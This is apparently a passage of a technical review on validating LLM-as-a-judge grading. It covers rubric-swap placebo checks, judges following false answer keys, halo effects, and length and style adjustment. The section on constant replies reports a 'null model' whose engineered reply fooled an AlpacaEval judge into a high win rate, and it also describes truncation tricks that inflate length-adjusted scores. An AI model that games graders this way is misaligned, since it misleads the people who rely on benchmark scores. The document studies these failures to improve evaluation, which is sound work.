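No published study appears to have tested a claimed improvement by regrading the same answers with other questions' rubrics. The closest example is a control in *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which studies how to generate rubrics. Its method places each criterion under a chain of broader headings. To check that the benefit comes from the meaning of these headings and not from a longer prompt, the control replaces the intermediate headings with mismatched ones from the same level and leaves everything else unchanged. This placebo tests a claimed improvement in the rubrics, whereas regrading with other questions' rubrics would test a claimed improvement in the answers.

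The evidence on mismatched criteria is indirect. It comes from experiments in which researchers kept the answers fixed and changed, reversed or removed the criteria, usually to find out how closely a judge follows them.

### Criterion fidelity

In *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, Uyar proposes that a good judge should change its verdict when the criterion's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. He calls this criterion fidelity. To measure it, he built groups of four items that share a task and two candidate answers. One item uses the original criterion, two use paraphrases of it, and one uses a reversed criterion under which the other answer should win.

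In the harder of Uyar's two tests, the candidates are two-sentence biographies of the same person. Both are true, but they differ in one fact, such as the person's field of work. The rubric gives more weight to one fact than to the other, and the reversed rubric swaps the weights. Because both biographies are true, a judge can't use its own knowledge to pick the correct one and has to rely on the rubric. Uyar ran 600 groups through two small open models and showed the candidates in both orders each time.

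| | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the original criterion | 78.3% | 72.7% |
| Right on all four versions | 49.8% | 21.7% |
| Right on the reversed criterion, if right on the original | 74.0% | 42.9% |
| Right on both paraphrases, if right on the original | 89.6% | 77.5% |
| Versions where the verdict changed with the order of the candidates | 29.2% | 94.4% |

Some drop from the first row to the second is inevitable, because being right four times out of four is a demanding standard. The third row is more informative, because Llama followed the reversed criterion less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The written criterion mostly determined Qwen's verdicts but had little effect on Llama's.

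Uyar examined 50 failures from each model by hand and attributed 34 of Qwen's and 36 of Llama's to the order of the candidates, so most of these failures are not evidence that the judges preferred their own opinions to the rubric. Telling the judges more firmly to follow the criterion raised Qwen's rate on all four versions to 67.0% but lowered Llama's to 13.2%, with Llama choosing the first biography 99.4% of the time. An evaluator who swaps rubrics in a comparison of two answers should therefore show the judge both orders, because a preference for the first answer may hide the rubric's effect.

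In Uyar's easier test, the criterion was an answer key for a factual question, and the reversed version listed a different answer as correct. Both models could follow a criterion almost perfectly when it contained the answer. Qwen was right on all four versions in 98.3% of groups and Llama in 97.2%.

The direction of the scoring scale can also affect judges' scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) kept the description of each score level but reversed the numbers, so that the best description had the lowest number, and then converted the scores back. Because judges can score the same answer differently each time, the study compared the result with a repeat of the original grading. Agreement between repeats ranged from 0.643 to 0.977. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, agreement after the reversal was no higher than this baseline, and every judge was affected to some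 degree. A swapped-rubric check needs a similar repeat, because otherwise the evaluator may mistake a judge's inconsistency for an effect of the rubric.

### When the rubric includes an answer key

Judges that follow an answer key so readily may also follow a false one. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, using 1,151 physics questions from school examinations and textbooks. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and three human markers supplied the reference marks. Five language models marked each answer three times, once without a solution, once with the correct solution, and once with a deliberately false one. DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five, made the false solutions by mechanically altering the correct ones, for instance by flipping a sign or introducing a factor of 10.

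| What the judges saw | Average error, as a share of available marks | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 0.127 | 0.849 |
| Correct solution | 0.083 | 0.885 |
| False solution | 0.316 | 0.772 |

These figures are for the average of the five models' marks. The false solution more than doubled the marking error, and many of the largest errors were on correct answers that got almost no marks because they didn't match it. All five models could mark these questions fairly well unaided, so the false solution overrode what they knew.

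The supplied false solution affected the size of the marks strongly and the order of the answers less. A judge that only compared answers with that solution would have given low marks to right and wrong answers alike, and the rank correlation would have collapsed, but it fell only to 0.772. The models may have kept using some of their own knowledge of physics, or credited working that the alteration had left intact.

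Whether this counts as a failure depends on the purpose. The instructions told the judges to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict, so they gave correct answers low marks partly because they were following instructions. A swapped-rubric check relies on this behavior, since it only works if the judge applies the criteria it is given. In ordinary marking, the same behavior is dangerous if nobody has checked the solutions.

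Rubrics often combine an answer key with other criteria, and Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested which part matters. Six configurations of two language models graded answers to twelve open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, first with the full rubric, then with the official answer but no criteria or score levels, and finally with none of these. Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that came from real differences between answers rather than disagreement between judges.

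The official answer affected the scores far more than the written criteria did. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone, and removing the criteria raised scores by only 0.016 of full marks. Removing the official answer as well reduced reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 0.074. Even then, the judges could tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question, apparently because they could work out the solution themselves.

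The experiment is small, with only five questions on which the answers differed much in quality. No human marked the answers, so the reliability figures show that the judges agreed, but not that they were right. Medical rubrics also separate criteria from the answer key less clearly. For example, the criterion "Recommends drinking more fluids" is also part of the answer, so removing such criteria would probably do more damage than it did in Lin's examination questions.

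An evaluator who swaps the criteria also has to swap any reference answer the judge sees. Otherwise the judge may keep grading against the original reference. The gain would then persist, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it came from polish.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts on HealthBench criteria from the text of each criterion, without showing it the answer. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on the two verdicts, was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.50 for always guessing the same verdict. Plain accuracy would exaggerate how well it did, because most verdicts in this data are "not met", and always guessing "not met" would be right 78% to 89% of the time, depending on which model wrote the answers.

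This does not by itself show that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If few models give an exact dose, a perfect judge would nearly always mark a criterion that demands one as unmet, and a classifier could learn to predict that verdict. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge this and ran two further experiments to test the judge directly.

In the first test, both answers in each pair were graded against the same criterion. A model wrote one answer to meet it and one to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the judge gave the correct verdicts 37.7% of the time, reversed them 17.8% of the time, and otherwise gave both answers the same verdict. Guessing would have produced about as many reversed pairs as correct ones, so the judge was responding to the answers, but only weakly.

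The second test kept the answer fixed and reversed the criterion, which is the fourth kind of mismatch in the table above. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% for those written by Llama. When it didn't reverse, the judge had nearly always marked both the original criterion and its opposite "not met", which happened in 82.4% of all Gemma cases and 64.7% of all Llama cases.

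Some of those double rejections may be correct. If the original criterion is "recommends antibiotics" and the reversed one is "advises against antibiotics", an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither. If the reversed criterion were a strict negation, such as "does not recommend antibiotics", every answer would meet exactly one of the two, so a double rejection would always be an error. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a stronger one might do better. With those reservations, the written criterion seems to have had limited influence on this judge's verdicts.

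A judge with a strong tendency to answer "not met" would give low scores on almost any swapped rubric, both before and after training, so the placebo score would be flat only because of this tendency. An evaluator can detect this by adding the judge's score on a criterion to its score on the criterion's strict negation. The two scores should sum to 1 for every answer, and a much lower total means that the judge rejects criteria by default.

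In essay marking, written guidance may have little effect even on larger models. Yeadon and colleagues had their five models mark 60 sets of short physics essays, first without guidance and then with the guidance that the human markers had used. The guidance raised the models' average mark from 52.4 to 53.6 out of 100, compared with a human average of 66.3. Adding five of the sets as examples, chosen from different levels and shown with their marks, had a much larger effect, raising the models' average to 64.0. It is impossible to say whether the new marks were better, because the human markers barely agreed on which essays were best.

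### Sharing only the names of the criteria

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) reports that judges regain 62% of their agreement when they share only the names of the rubric's dimensions. The claim suggests that the detailed criteria under each name hardly matter, so the source of the figure is worth checking.

Three judges (Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) graded writing by two language models. When each judge wrote its own rubric for each task, the correlation between the judges' scores averaged about 0.24. The researchers then gave all three the same five category names (content, style, structure, language and creativity), but each judge still wrote its own criteria under them. The correlation rose to about 0.62. The claim's 62% figure is the increase of 0.38 as a share of the final 0.62. "Restored" is a little misleading, since the percentage does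 not compare the increase with an earlier level of agreement that the judges had lost.

The starting point is also uncertain. Another comparison in the same paper gives correlations of 0.426 and 0.529 for the two writing models when judges use the paper's rubric-writing procedure, compared with 0.224 and 0.254 here. The two comparisons may have used different versions of the procedure. If the higher correlations are the right starting points, sharing names would account for roughly a quarter of the final agreement.

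Song and colleagues also had all the judges use one complete rubric, written by Claude. Compared with sharing only the names of the criteria, this raised the correlation from 0.543 to 0.606 for one writing model and lowered it from 0.702 to 0.649 for the other. Sharing the full text therefore did not consistently increase agreement.

They interpret the agreement as largely an illusion that arises because judges fall back on fluency and formatting. But judges who write separate rubrics may be measuring different things, and would likely agree more once they all measure the same five. Without human marks, the experiment can't distinguish the two explanations. It shows that the names had a large effect on agreement, but not that judges ignored the criteria under those names. Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. The clarified rubrics in *Agreement Without Alignment* made judges agree more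 with one another, but not detectably more with human experts.

Swapping rubrics between questions can fail as a check when every rubric in the collection has a heading such as "accuracy" or "completeness". A judge given a kidney-stone answer and an asthma rubric may grade how accurate the answer is about kidney stones and pay little attention to the asthma criteria under the heading. A real improvement in the answer would then raise the swapped score. Removing the headings before the swap avoids this.

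Other evidence suggests that the content of a rubric does matter for choosing the better answer. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges did persistently worse with rubrics they wrote themselves than with rubrics written by humans, and giving them more computation did not close the gap. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which used rubrics to train models, every method with question-specific rubrics beat the methods without rubrics on a set of HealthBench questions. Rubrics also worked better for training when the model that wrote them had seen a reference answer, which fits Lin's finding that much of a rubric's value lies in the answer it contains.

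## Whether the judge can tell one criterion from another

A mismatched criterion is informative only if the judge can score it independently of the target. Suppose training made the kidney-stone advice more accurate but did not change its tone, and the evaluator uses warmth as the placebo criterion. A judge impressed by the better advice may raise the warmth score too. The evaluator would then see both scores rise and wrongly attribute the increases to polish. As with any negative control, the judge must also be able to detect a change in warmth when there is one.

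### Two criteria and two judges

The standard check for this problem is Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations. The smallest useful version has two criteria and two judges. In the invented example below, both judges score the same 200 answers for accuracy and warmth.

| | Judge 1, accuracy | Judge 1, warmth | Judge 2, accuracy | Judge 2, warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
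| Judge 1, accuracy | 0.90 | | | |
| Judge 1, warmth | 0.75 | 0.88 | | |
| Judge 2, accuracy | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.91 | |
| Judge 2, warmth | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

The diagonal shows how consistent each judge's scores are when it scores the same answers twice. The two judges' accuracy scores correlate at 0.60 and their warmth scores at 0.58, which is the evidence for convergent validity.

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), an ergonomics paper that uses the same method, lists the comparisons that test discriminant validity. First, two judges' scores on the same criterion should correlate more strongly than their scores on different criteria. The example passes narrowly, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.58 against 0.50 and 0.48. Second, two judges' scores on the same criterion should also correlate more strongly than one judge's scores on different criteria.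 The example fails this test because each judge's accuracy and warmth scores correlate at 0.75 or 0.72, which means that sharing a judge relates two scores more closely than sharing a criterion does.

Convention determines how large the difference should be. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), which gave language models two questionnaires covering the same traits, required the convergent correlation to exceed the discriminant ones by more than 0.40 on average. For the two judges in the example, the difference is only about 0.1.

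The table assumes that the judges are separate methods, but two language models may not be. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities over the permitted answers and writes no text. On all seven of the paper's datasets with graded criteria, the four judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, average agreement was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 with the labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models also repeated 96.0% of the wrong answers that Jev gave most confidently, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

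If both judges score long answers higher, this shared bias raises every correlation in the table, including the two that are supposed to show convergent validity. Human ratings make a better second method, though they can also be hard to interpret. Rao and Callison-Burch note that HelpSteer2's human scores for correctness correlate at 0.94 with its scores for overall helpfulness. This may be because correct answers are more helpful, or because the raters showed a halo effect too.

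*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), an early study that used human ratings as the second method, found the same kind of failure. A model's scores for one quality could correlate better with human scores for a clearly different quality than with human scores for the same quality. The models' scores for different qualities also correlated with each other more strongly than the humans' did. GPT-4, then among the strongest models, showed the same pattern.

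### When five criteria behave like one

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) audited Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. They asked four judges to compare the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict in the same reply. They converted each comparison to a score from 1 to 5.

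Averaged over the four judges, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. At face value, these correlations imply that a placebo check using style as the placebo for correctness would be close to useless, because the two scores would nearly always move together.

The figure probably exaggerates the halo, however, because the models in this part of the audit ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. A model that can barely write a sentence will score badly on correctness, completeness and style even with a perfect judge. The instructions also linked some of the criteria by telling judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. A fairer placebo check would compare answers of similar overall quality, such as those from one model before and after training.

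Feuer and colleagues defined two measures for the audit. The first, schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that can be predicted from the five criterion scores. They fitted one regression in which each criterion has a fixed weight and another that adds squares and products of the scores, and kept whichever fit better. The table gives the unexplained share for judges that did not reason before answering, and the share of scores that the researchers could not extract from the replies.

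| Judge | Unexplained variation in verdicts | Scores not extracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.06% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% | 8.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 0.8–5.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 13.5–16.7% |

Reasoning lowered the unexplained share to 51.9% for QwQ and 70.8% for DeepSeek. Failed extractions can't be the main cause of the unexplained variation, at least for QwQ, whose unexplained share stayed near 60% whether 5.2% or 0.8% of its scores were missing. Even a judge that followed its instructions perfectly would leave some variation unexplained, because it had to decide how much each criterion matters for each request, whereas the regression applies the same weights to every request.

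The criteria are almost interchangeable yet predict the verdict poorly, which is possible if single verdicts are noisy and the noise averages out across many requests. When Feuer and colleagues repeated the regression after converting verdicts into Elo ratings, which summarize each model's wins and losses, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation.

The second measure, psychometric validity, gives each criterion a score from 0 to 1. Half of it comes from internal consistency, meaning whether the judge's scores on that criterion hang together across requests. The other half combines two measures of separation:

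- The cross-loading ratio compares how strongly a criterion relates to its own underlying dimension with how strongly it relates to any other. A ratio of 1 earns nothing and a ratio of 2 earns full marks.
- The heterotrait-monotrait ratio divides the average correlation between two criteria by the average correlation within them. A ratio of 0 earns full marks and a ratio of 0.85 or more earns nothing.

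Feuer and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the two, so a criterion that fails either test scores zero for separation. They then reduce each criterion's score in proportion to its missing judgments and average across criteria. GPT-3.5-Turbo did worst on safety, where 33% of its scores were missing.

This index is a poor guide for choosing a placebo criterion. A criterion that the judge cannot separate from the others at all can still score 0.5 if the judge is consistent. Scores for correctness, completeness and style were all highly consistent, yet Feuer and colleagues concluded that judges frequently confuse these criteria. The two separation measures are a better guide on their own.

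### Correlation that is not halo

A high correlation between scores on two criteria can also be correct. Students who organize an essay well often have good grammar, so the two scores should correlate even if the grader considers each one carefully. To detect halo, the evaluator has to remove the part of the correlation that comes from the essays themselves.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, attempted this with 12 language-model judges and 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving examination. The examination has five competencies, each scored from 0 to 200. Sunkavalli preregistered the study, which means fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The method starts with a statistical model that predicts every score. Leaving out a term for repeated gradings, it is:

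- log odds of level k rather than level k − 1 = essay quality − judge severity − competency difficulty − threshold for level k

Residual halo is the correlation between a judge's departures from these predictions on two competencies, averaged over pairs of competencies. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an essay 120 on each of five competencies. If the judge gives 160 on all five, every score is above its prediction by the same amount, which suggests a halo. If the judge gives 160 for grammar and 80 for argument, the departures go in opposite directions and don't suggest a halo.

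The judges' raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, and their residual halo averaged 0.264, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. The human scores had a raw correlation of 0.64, well within the judges' range, so the raw correlations alone could not show that the judges had an unusual halo.

The preregistered comparison used pairs of trained human raters who had scored English essays from a different collection on several traits. Their residual halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set of essays and 0.26 on another. The judges' residual halo exceeded the pooled human figure by slightly more than the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the judges and human raters had scored different essays, in different languages, on different traits.

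Sunkavalli then had 11 of the judges score the English essays on the same traits the humans scored. The result reversed when Sunkavalli analyzed the judges' and humans' scores together.

| Essay set | Judges, range | Judges, median | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had a higher residual halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli still treats the question as open, partly because he ran this check only after seeing the first result.

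The human figures also changed a lot, from 0.00–0.26 when the analysis included only humans to 0.36–0.59 when it included the judges. One possible reason is that 11 of the 13 raters in the joint analysis were language models, so their scores largely determined each essay's estimated quality. If a human rated an essay higher overall than the language models did, all of that human's trait scores would be above the prediction, and the calculation would count this as halo. The joint analysis may therefore overstate the humans' halo. A judge's residual halo depends on which other raters are in the analysis, so an evaluator can't look up a fixed value for it.

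A judge can spoil a placebo check even if its halo effect is no larger than a trained person's. The evaluator needs to know how much a real improvement on one criterion raises the score on another, and neither kind of correlation measures that.

### Whether judges notice a changed construct

Editing the answers is a more direct test. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims that may go further than their evidence. Harmless edits left the strength of the claim unchanged, for example by reordering its clauses. Meaningful edits made it broader ("some" becomes "all") or more confident (removing "may"). The judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones.

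Three people independently labelled 478 edits without knowing what each edit was meant to do, and an edit counted only if at least two of their labels matched its intended effect. To compare the judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a graded score and set its cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same for at least 90% of the harmless edits.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
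|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier | Yes | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to another domain | Yes | 44.5% |
| Remove a condition | Yes | 37.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Yes | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Yes | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Change the register | No | 5.3% |
| Change the format | No | 2.9% |

The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected only 56.1% of the meaningful edits. On average, the judges detected 38.3% of edits that broadened a claim and 26.2% of those that made it more confident, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges detected broadening more often, though one did so by only 0.3 points. Chen and colleagues also claim in the abstract that prompting for accuracy moves the two kinds of overstatement in opposite directions, but they did not run that experiment.

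Suppose an evaluator uses "does not overstate the evidence" as the placebo criterion for a training run meant to improve completeness. If training also made the model drop its hedges, judges like these would miss about four in five of the changes, and the flat placebo score would be misleading. The same judge can be good at one criterion and poor at a closely related one. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes software for grading with rubrics, reports recall (the share of true cases that the judge finds) of 0.70 for brevity but 0.14 for verbosity.

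The 94.5% figure does not cover padding, which is one of the main artefacts a placebo check is meant to detect. Chen and colleagues planned two harmless edits that lengthened the text, but dropped both because the human annotators disagreed about whether the added detail changed the claim.

A judge that agrees well with human labels may still have these problems. Chen and colleagues' predictor read only surface form, yet it also agreed with many of the labels. The task was to predict which of two answers was labeled as better, so chance agreement is 50%.

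| Label set | Source of the labels | Labels the predictor reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was constructed | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was constructed | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How each pair was constructed | 54.7% |

The paper lists five public sets, but HelpSteer2 has no paired figure because it rates answers individually. RM-Bench came closest to chance, probably because its designers wrote the answers in every pair at three levels of style. RewardBench's designers had tried to keep preferred answers no longer than rejected ones, so always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

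The human votes were the easiest to predict from surface form. People may have voted for length and layout, or the better answers may also have been longer and better organized. Chen and colleagues could not tell which. Either way, if a judge and a human both respond to layout, their agreement would look like convergent validity in the table with two criteria and two judges.

### How halo shrinks a real gain

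When polish raises the accuracy score, this halo effect is part of the shared artefact that a placebo check is meant to detect. But when better medical content raises the warmth score, the halo adds to the leakage term.

Let h be the share of a real improvement in accuracy that the judge also adds to the warmth score. With t, g and k as before, and no other leakage:

- target change = t + k·g
- placebo change = g + h·t
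- target change − k × placebo change = t·(1 − k·h)

With k = 1 and h = 0.3, simple subtraction loses 30% of the specific effect. With k = 2 it loses 60%, because the evaluator subtracts the leaked improvement twice. An evaluator who assumes a large k to be cautious about polish therefore loses more of the specific effect to halo.

If h is known, dividing by 1 − k·h corrects the estimate. In the earlier example with 200 prompts, the target score rose by 0.12 and the placebo score by 0.05. The corrected specific effects are:

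| Share h passed on by halo | Specific effect if k = 1 | Specific effect if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

If h were about 0.42 (0.05/0.12), halo alone would account for the whole placebo gain, and the full target gain of 0.12 would be real. So when the placebo score rises, the evaluator needs an estimate of h to tell how much of the target gain to reject.

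For a causal test of whether the judge can tell one criterion from another, the evaluator needs answers in which only the target quality has changed. The two-judge table and residual halo can't provide this test because both consist of correlations.

One way to get them is to have a doctor correct the medical errors in some of the untrained model's answers while keeping their length, layout and tone. If the judge's accuracy score rises by 0.10 and its warmth score by 0.03, h is 0.3. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* used a similar design, with 18 kinds of edit that each targeted one quality and were checked by human annotators. Evaluators should include the uncertainty in h when calculating the interval for the specific effect, because small errors in h matter a lot when k·h is close to 1.

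Some criteria are more prone to the halo effect than others. Warmth is a general impression, so a judge can easily give a higher warmth score to an answer it rates highly overall. There is much less room for this with a specific criterion such as "Names the correct inhaler", swapped in from an asthma rubric, although scores on such criteria usually start close to zero.

### Grading each criterion in a separate call

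Grading each criterion in a separate call keeps a judge's score on one criterion from depending on the others. It can't remove the halo effect entirely, because the judge still reads the whole answer in each call and can form an overall impression of it.

The most direct evidence that separate calls help comes from Sunkavalli. Six of the cheaper judges regraded 125 of the Portuguese essays with a separate call for each competency (3,750 calls in total). The median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was exploratory, added after the preregistered analyses, and covered only one examination.

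Noise may also explain some of the drop. The judges ran at a setting that makes their scores vary from call to call. With separate calls, this random variation differs between competencies, which lowers the correlations even if the halo stays the same. An evaluator can average several calls per criterion to reduce the noise, then check whether the drop remains.

Other studies found that the main problems persisted when judges scored each criterion in a separate call. When Feuer and colleagues had judges grade correctness, conciseness and style separately, the absolute scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They took this as evidence that the overlap between criteria does not come from scoring them all at once. That seems reasonable for rankings, but the models differed so much in ability that their ranking would probably have stayed stable even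 if separate calls had removed much of the halo effect.

Rao and Callison-Burch ran their three language-model judges both ways on nine datasets. Either way, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on every dataset with graded criteria, and their accuracy relative to the classifiers changed little. These comparisons measure agreement and accuracy, not halo, so they don't contradict Sunkavalli's result. But they suggest that separate calls won't make two similar judges independent methods.

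Grading one criterion at a time cost about 1.8 times as much as grading the whole rubric for two of the judges and 1.2 times as much for the third, although a change in how an intermediary routed the third judge's requests may have affected that last figure. The extra cost is probably worth paying for a placebo check, since the possible benefit is large and the evaluator has to grade the target and placebo criteria anyway.

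The evaluator should grade both criteria with the same method before and after training. Absolute scores can differ so much between methods that grading the old answers with the whole rubric and the new ones criterion by criterion could show a gain even if the answers had not improved. Changing the judge's version is just as risky. In Sunkavalli's study, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score of the same essays by 133 points out of 1,000.

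None of these studies measured whether separate calls reduce h, the share of a real improvement that reaches the placebo score. Halving residual halo would not necessarily halve h. An evaluator can find out for a particular judge by grading the answers with corrected medical errors both in separate calls and in a single call, then comparing how much the warmth score rises.

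## Irrelevant answers and adjustment for length and formatting

An evaluator can also keep the rubric and give the judge a placebo answer, which has the form of a good response but no relevant content. The main alternative is statistical adjustment, in which the evaluator measures features such as length and formatting, estimates how much they affect the score, and subtracts that effect.

### Constant replies

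The best-known placebo answers come from *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024), which tested "null models" on AlpacaEval 2.0. A null model returns the same text whatever the instruction. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo was both judge and baseline. The win rate is the average probability the judge assigns to the evaluated model's response being better. One null model, whose reply was engineered to confuse the judge, had a win rate of 76.9%, or 86.5% after the benchmark's adjustment for length. The best verified result from a real model at the time was 57.5% after adjustment.

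This shows that replies without any content could raise a score on the benchmark. It doesn't show that real models got their scores in a similar way, and it applies to a judge from 2023. Simpler constant replies, which consisted only of claims to be accurate or well organized, had win rates below 1%, so an evaluator who tried only those would have found nothing wrong with the judge.

More recent judges pass at least the easiest version of this test when they have a rubric. In the examination study by Lin, six judges from two newer model families gave an empty answer sheet a zero in all 432 gradings. But an empty sheet has no length or polish, so grading one doesn't test whether a judge rewards them.

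A good answer to a different question makes a better placebo because it has a realistic length, layout and tone. However, grading an asthma answer against the kidney-stone rubric pairs an answer with the wrong rubric, just as swapping the rubrics does, so the score will again start near zero. The simple constant replies on AlpacaEval had a similar problem because they were compared with competent answers, and could have earned some credit for form while still losing almost every time.

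### Negating, deleting and padding

Evaluators can avoid this floor by starting with real answers and damaging them by increasing amounts. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu did this on HealthBench and on WildBench, a benchmark of general user requests. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted parts of the answer at random, or added irrelevant text, and measured how the score changed.

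Negation lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Sharma and colleagues found the benchmarks much less responsive to padding, which often had to affect over 35% of sentences before the score fell by 25%. These figures alone don't establish the contrast because they are in different units. If the slope is the change in score as the negated share goes from 0 to 1, a HealthBench answer that starts at 0.5 would lose a quarter of its score once about a third of its sentences were negated, which is close to the 35% threshold for padding. However, the lay summary of *RubricRobustness* reports that graders reliably caught reversed meaning but often failed to penalize irrelevant filler.

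Whether that is a fault depends on what the score is meant to measure. Sharma and colleagues expect a trustworthy grader to lower its score whenever an answer gets worse. But if an answer about kidney stones contains all the right advice, adding irrelevant sentences doesn't remove any of it, and the judge has no reason to deduct points if the rubric has no criterion for relevance.

A placebo check mainly tests whether padding raises the score. If it does, the judge rewards length itself. If the score stays flat, the judge doesn't reward irrelevant length, but it may still reward padding that stays on topic.

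### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval's own adjustment is a good example of the statistical approach. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if the model's responses were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this regression to the judge's preferences:

- log odds that model m beats baseline b on instruction x = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ·tanh(L/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)·γₓ

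The log odds are the logarithm of the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. The symbols are:

- θₘ and θ_b are the general strengths of the model and the baseline.
- L is the length of the model's response minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference.
- φ is the strength of the length effect for this pair of models.
- tanh is a function that rises steadily for small differences and levels off at 1 for large ones, so each additional sentence matters less than the one before.
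- γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψₘ and ψ_b are the degrees to which each model's results depend on it.

To calculate the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log odds into a probability for each instruction, and average the probabilities.

Suppose the model's strength is 0.4 below the baseline's, φ is 0.8, and the difficulty term is zero (the numbers are invented). If the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61. The log odds of the model winning are then 0.21, a 55% chance. Without the length term they are −0.4, a 40% chance. The model seemed slightly better than the baseline only because it wrote more. A response three standard deviations longer than the baseline's would raise the chance only to 60%, because tanh levels off.

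To test the adjustment, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise to detailed | Adjusted win rate, concise to detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |

The gap almost vanished for Mixtral but fell only from 15 points to 12 for Claude 2.1. Claude 2.1's detailed responses may have contained more useful content, or the regression may have missed part of the length effect, and the win rates can't be used to tell which.

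The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous models' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for this improvement is modest (p = 0.07), and the site's voters may themselves favour long answers.

Adjusting for length can also produce false gains. If a developer cuts a model's worst responses down to a few characters, the regression attributes their failure to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's responses, adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced the adjusted figure to 12.2%. Adjustment also raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its short reply.

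### Style control

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a similar regression for the human votes on Chatbot Arena, and extends it to formatting:

- log odds that model A beats model B = β_A − β_B + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + w₄z₄

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, which determine their places on the leaderboard. The z terms are the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold passages and lists, and each w is the size of that feature's effect. Each z starts as (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count), so a 20-token difference counts for more between short answers (40 against 20 gives 0.33) than between long ones (520 against 500 gives 0.02). LMSYS then rescales the four features to make their effects comparable. Unlike AlpacaEval's φ, the w values are the same for all models.

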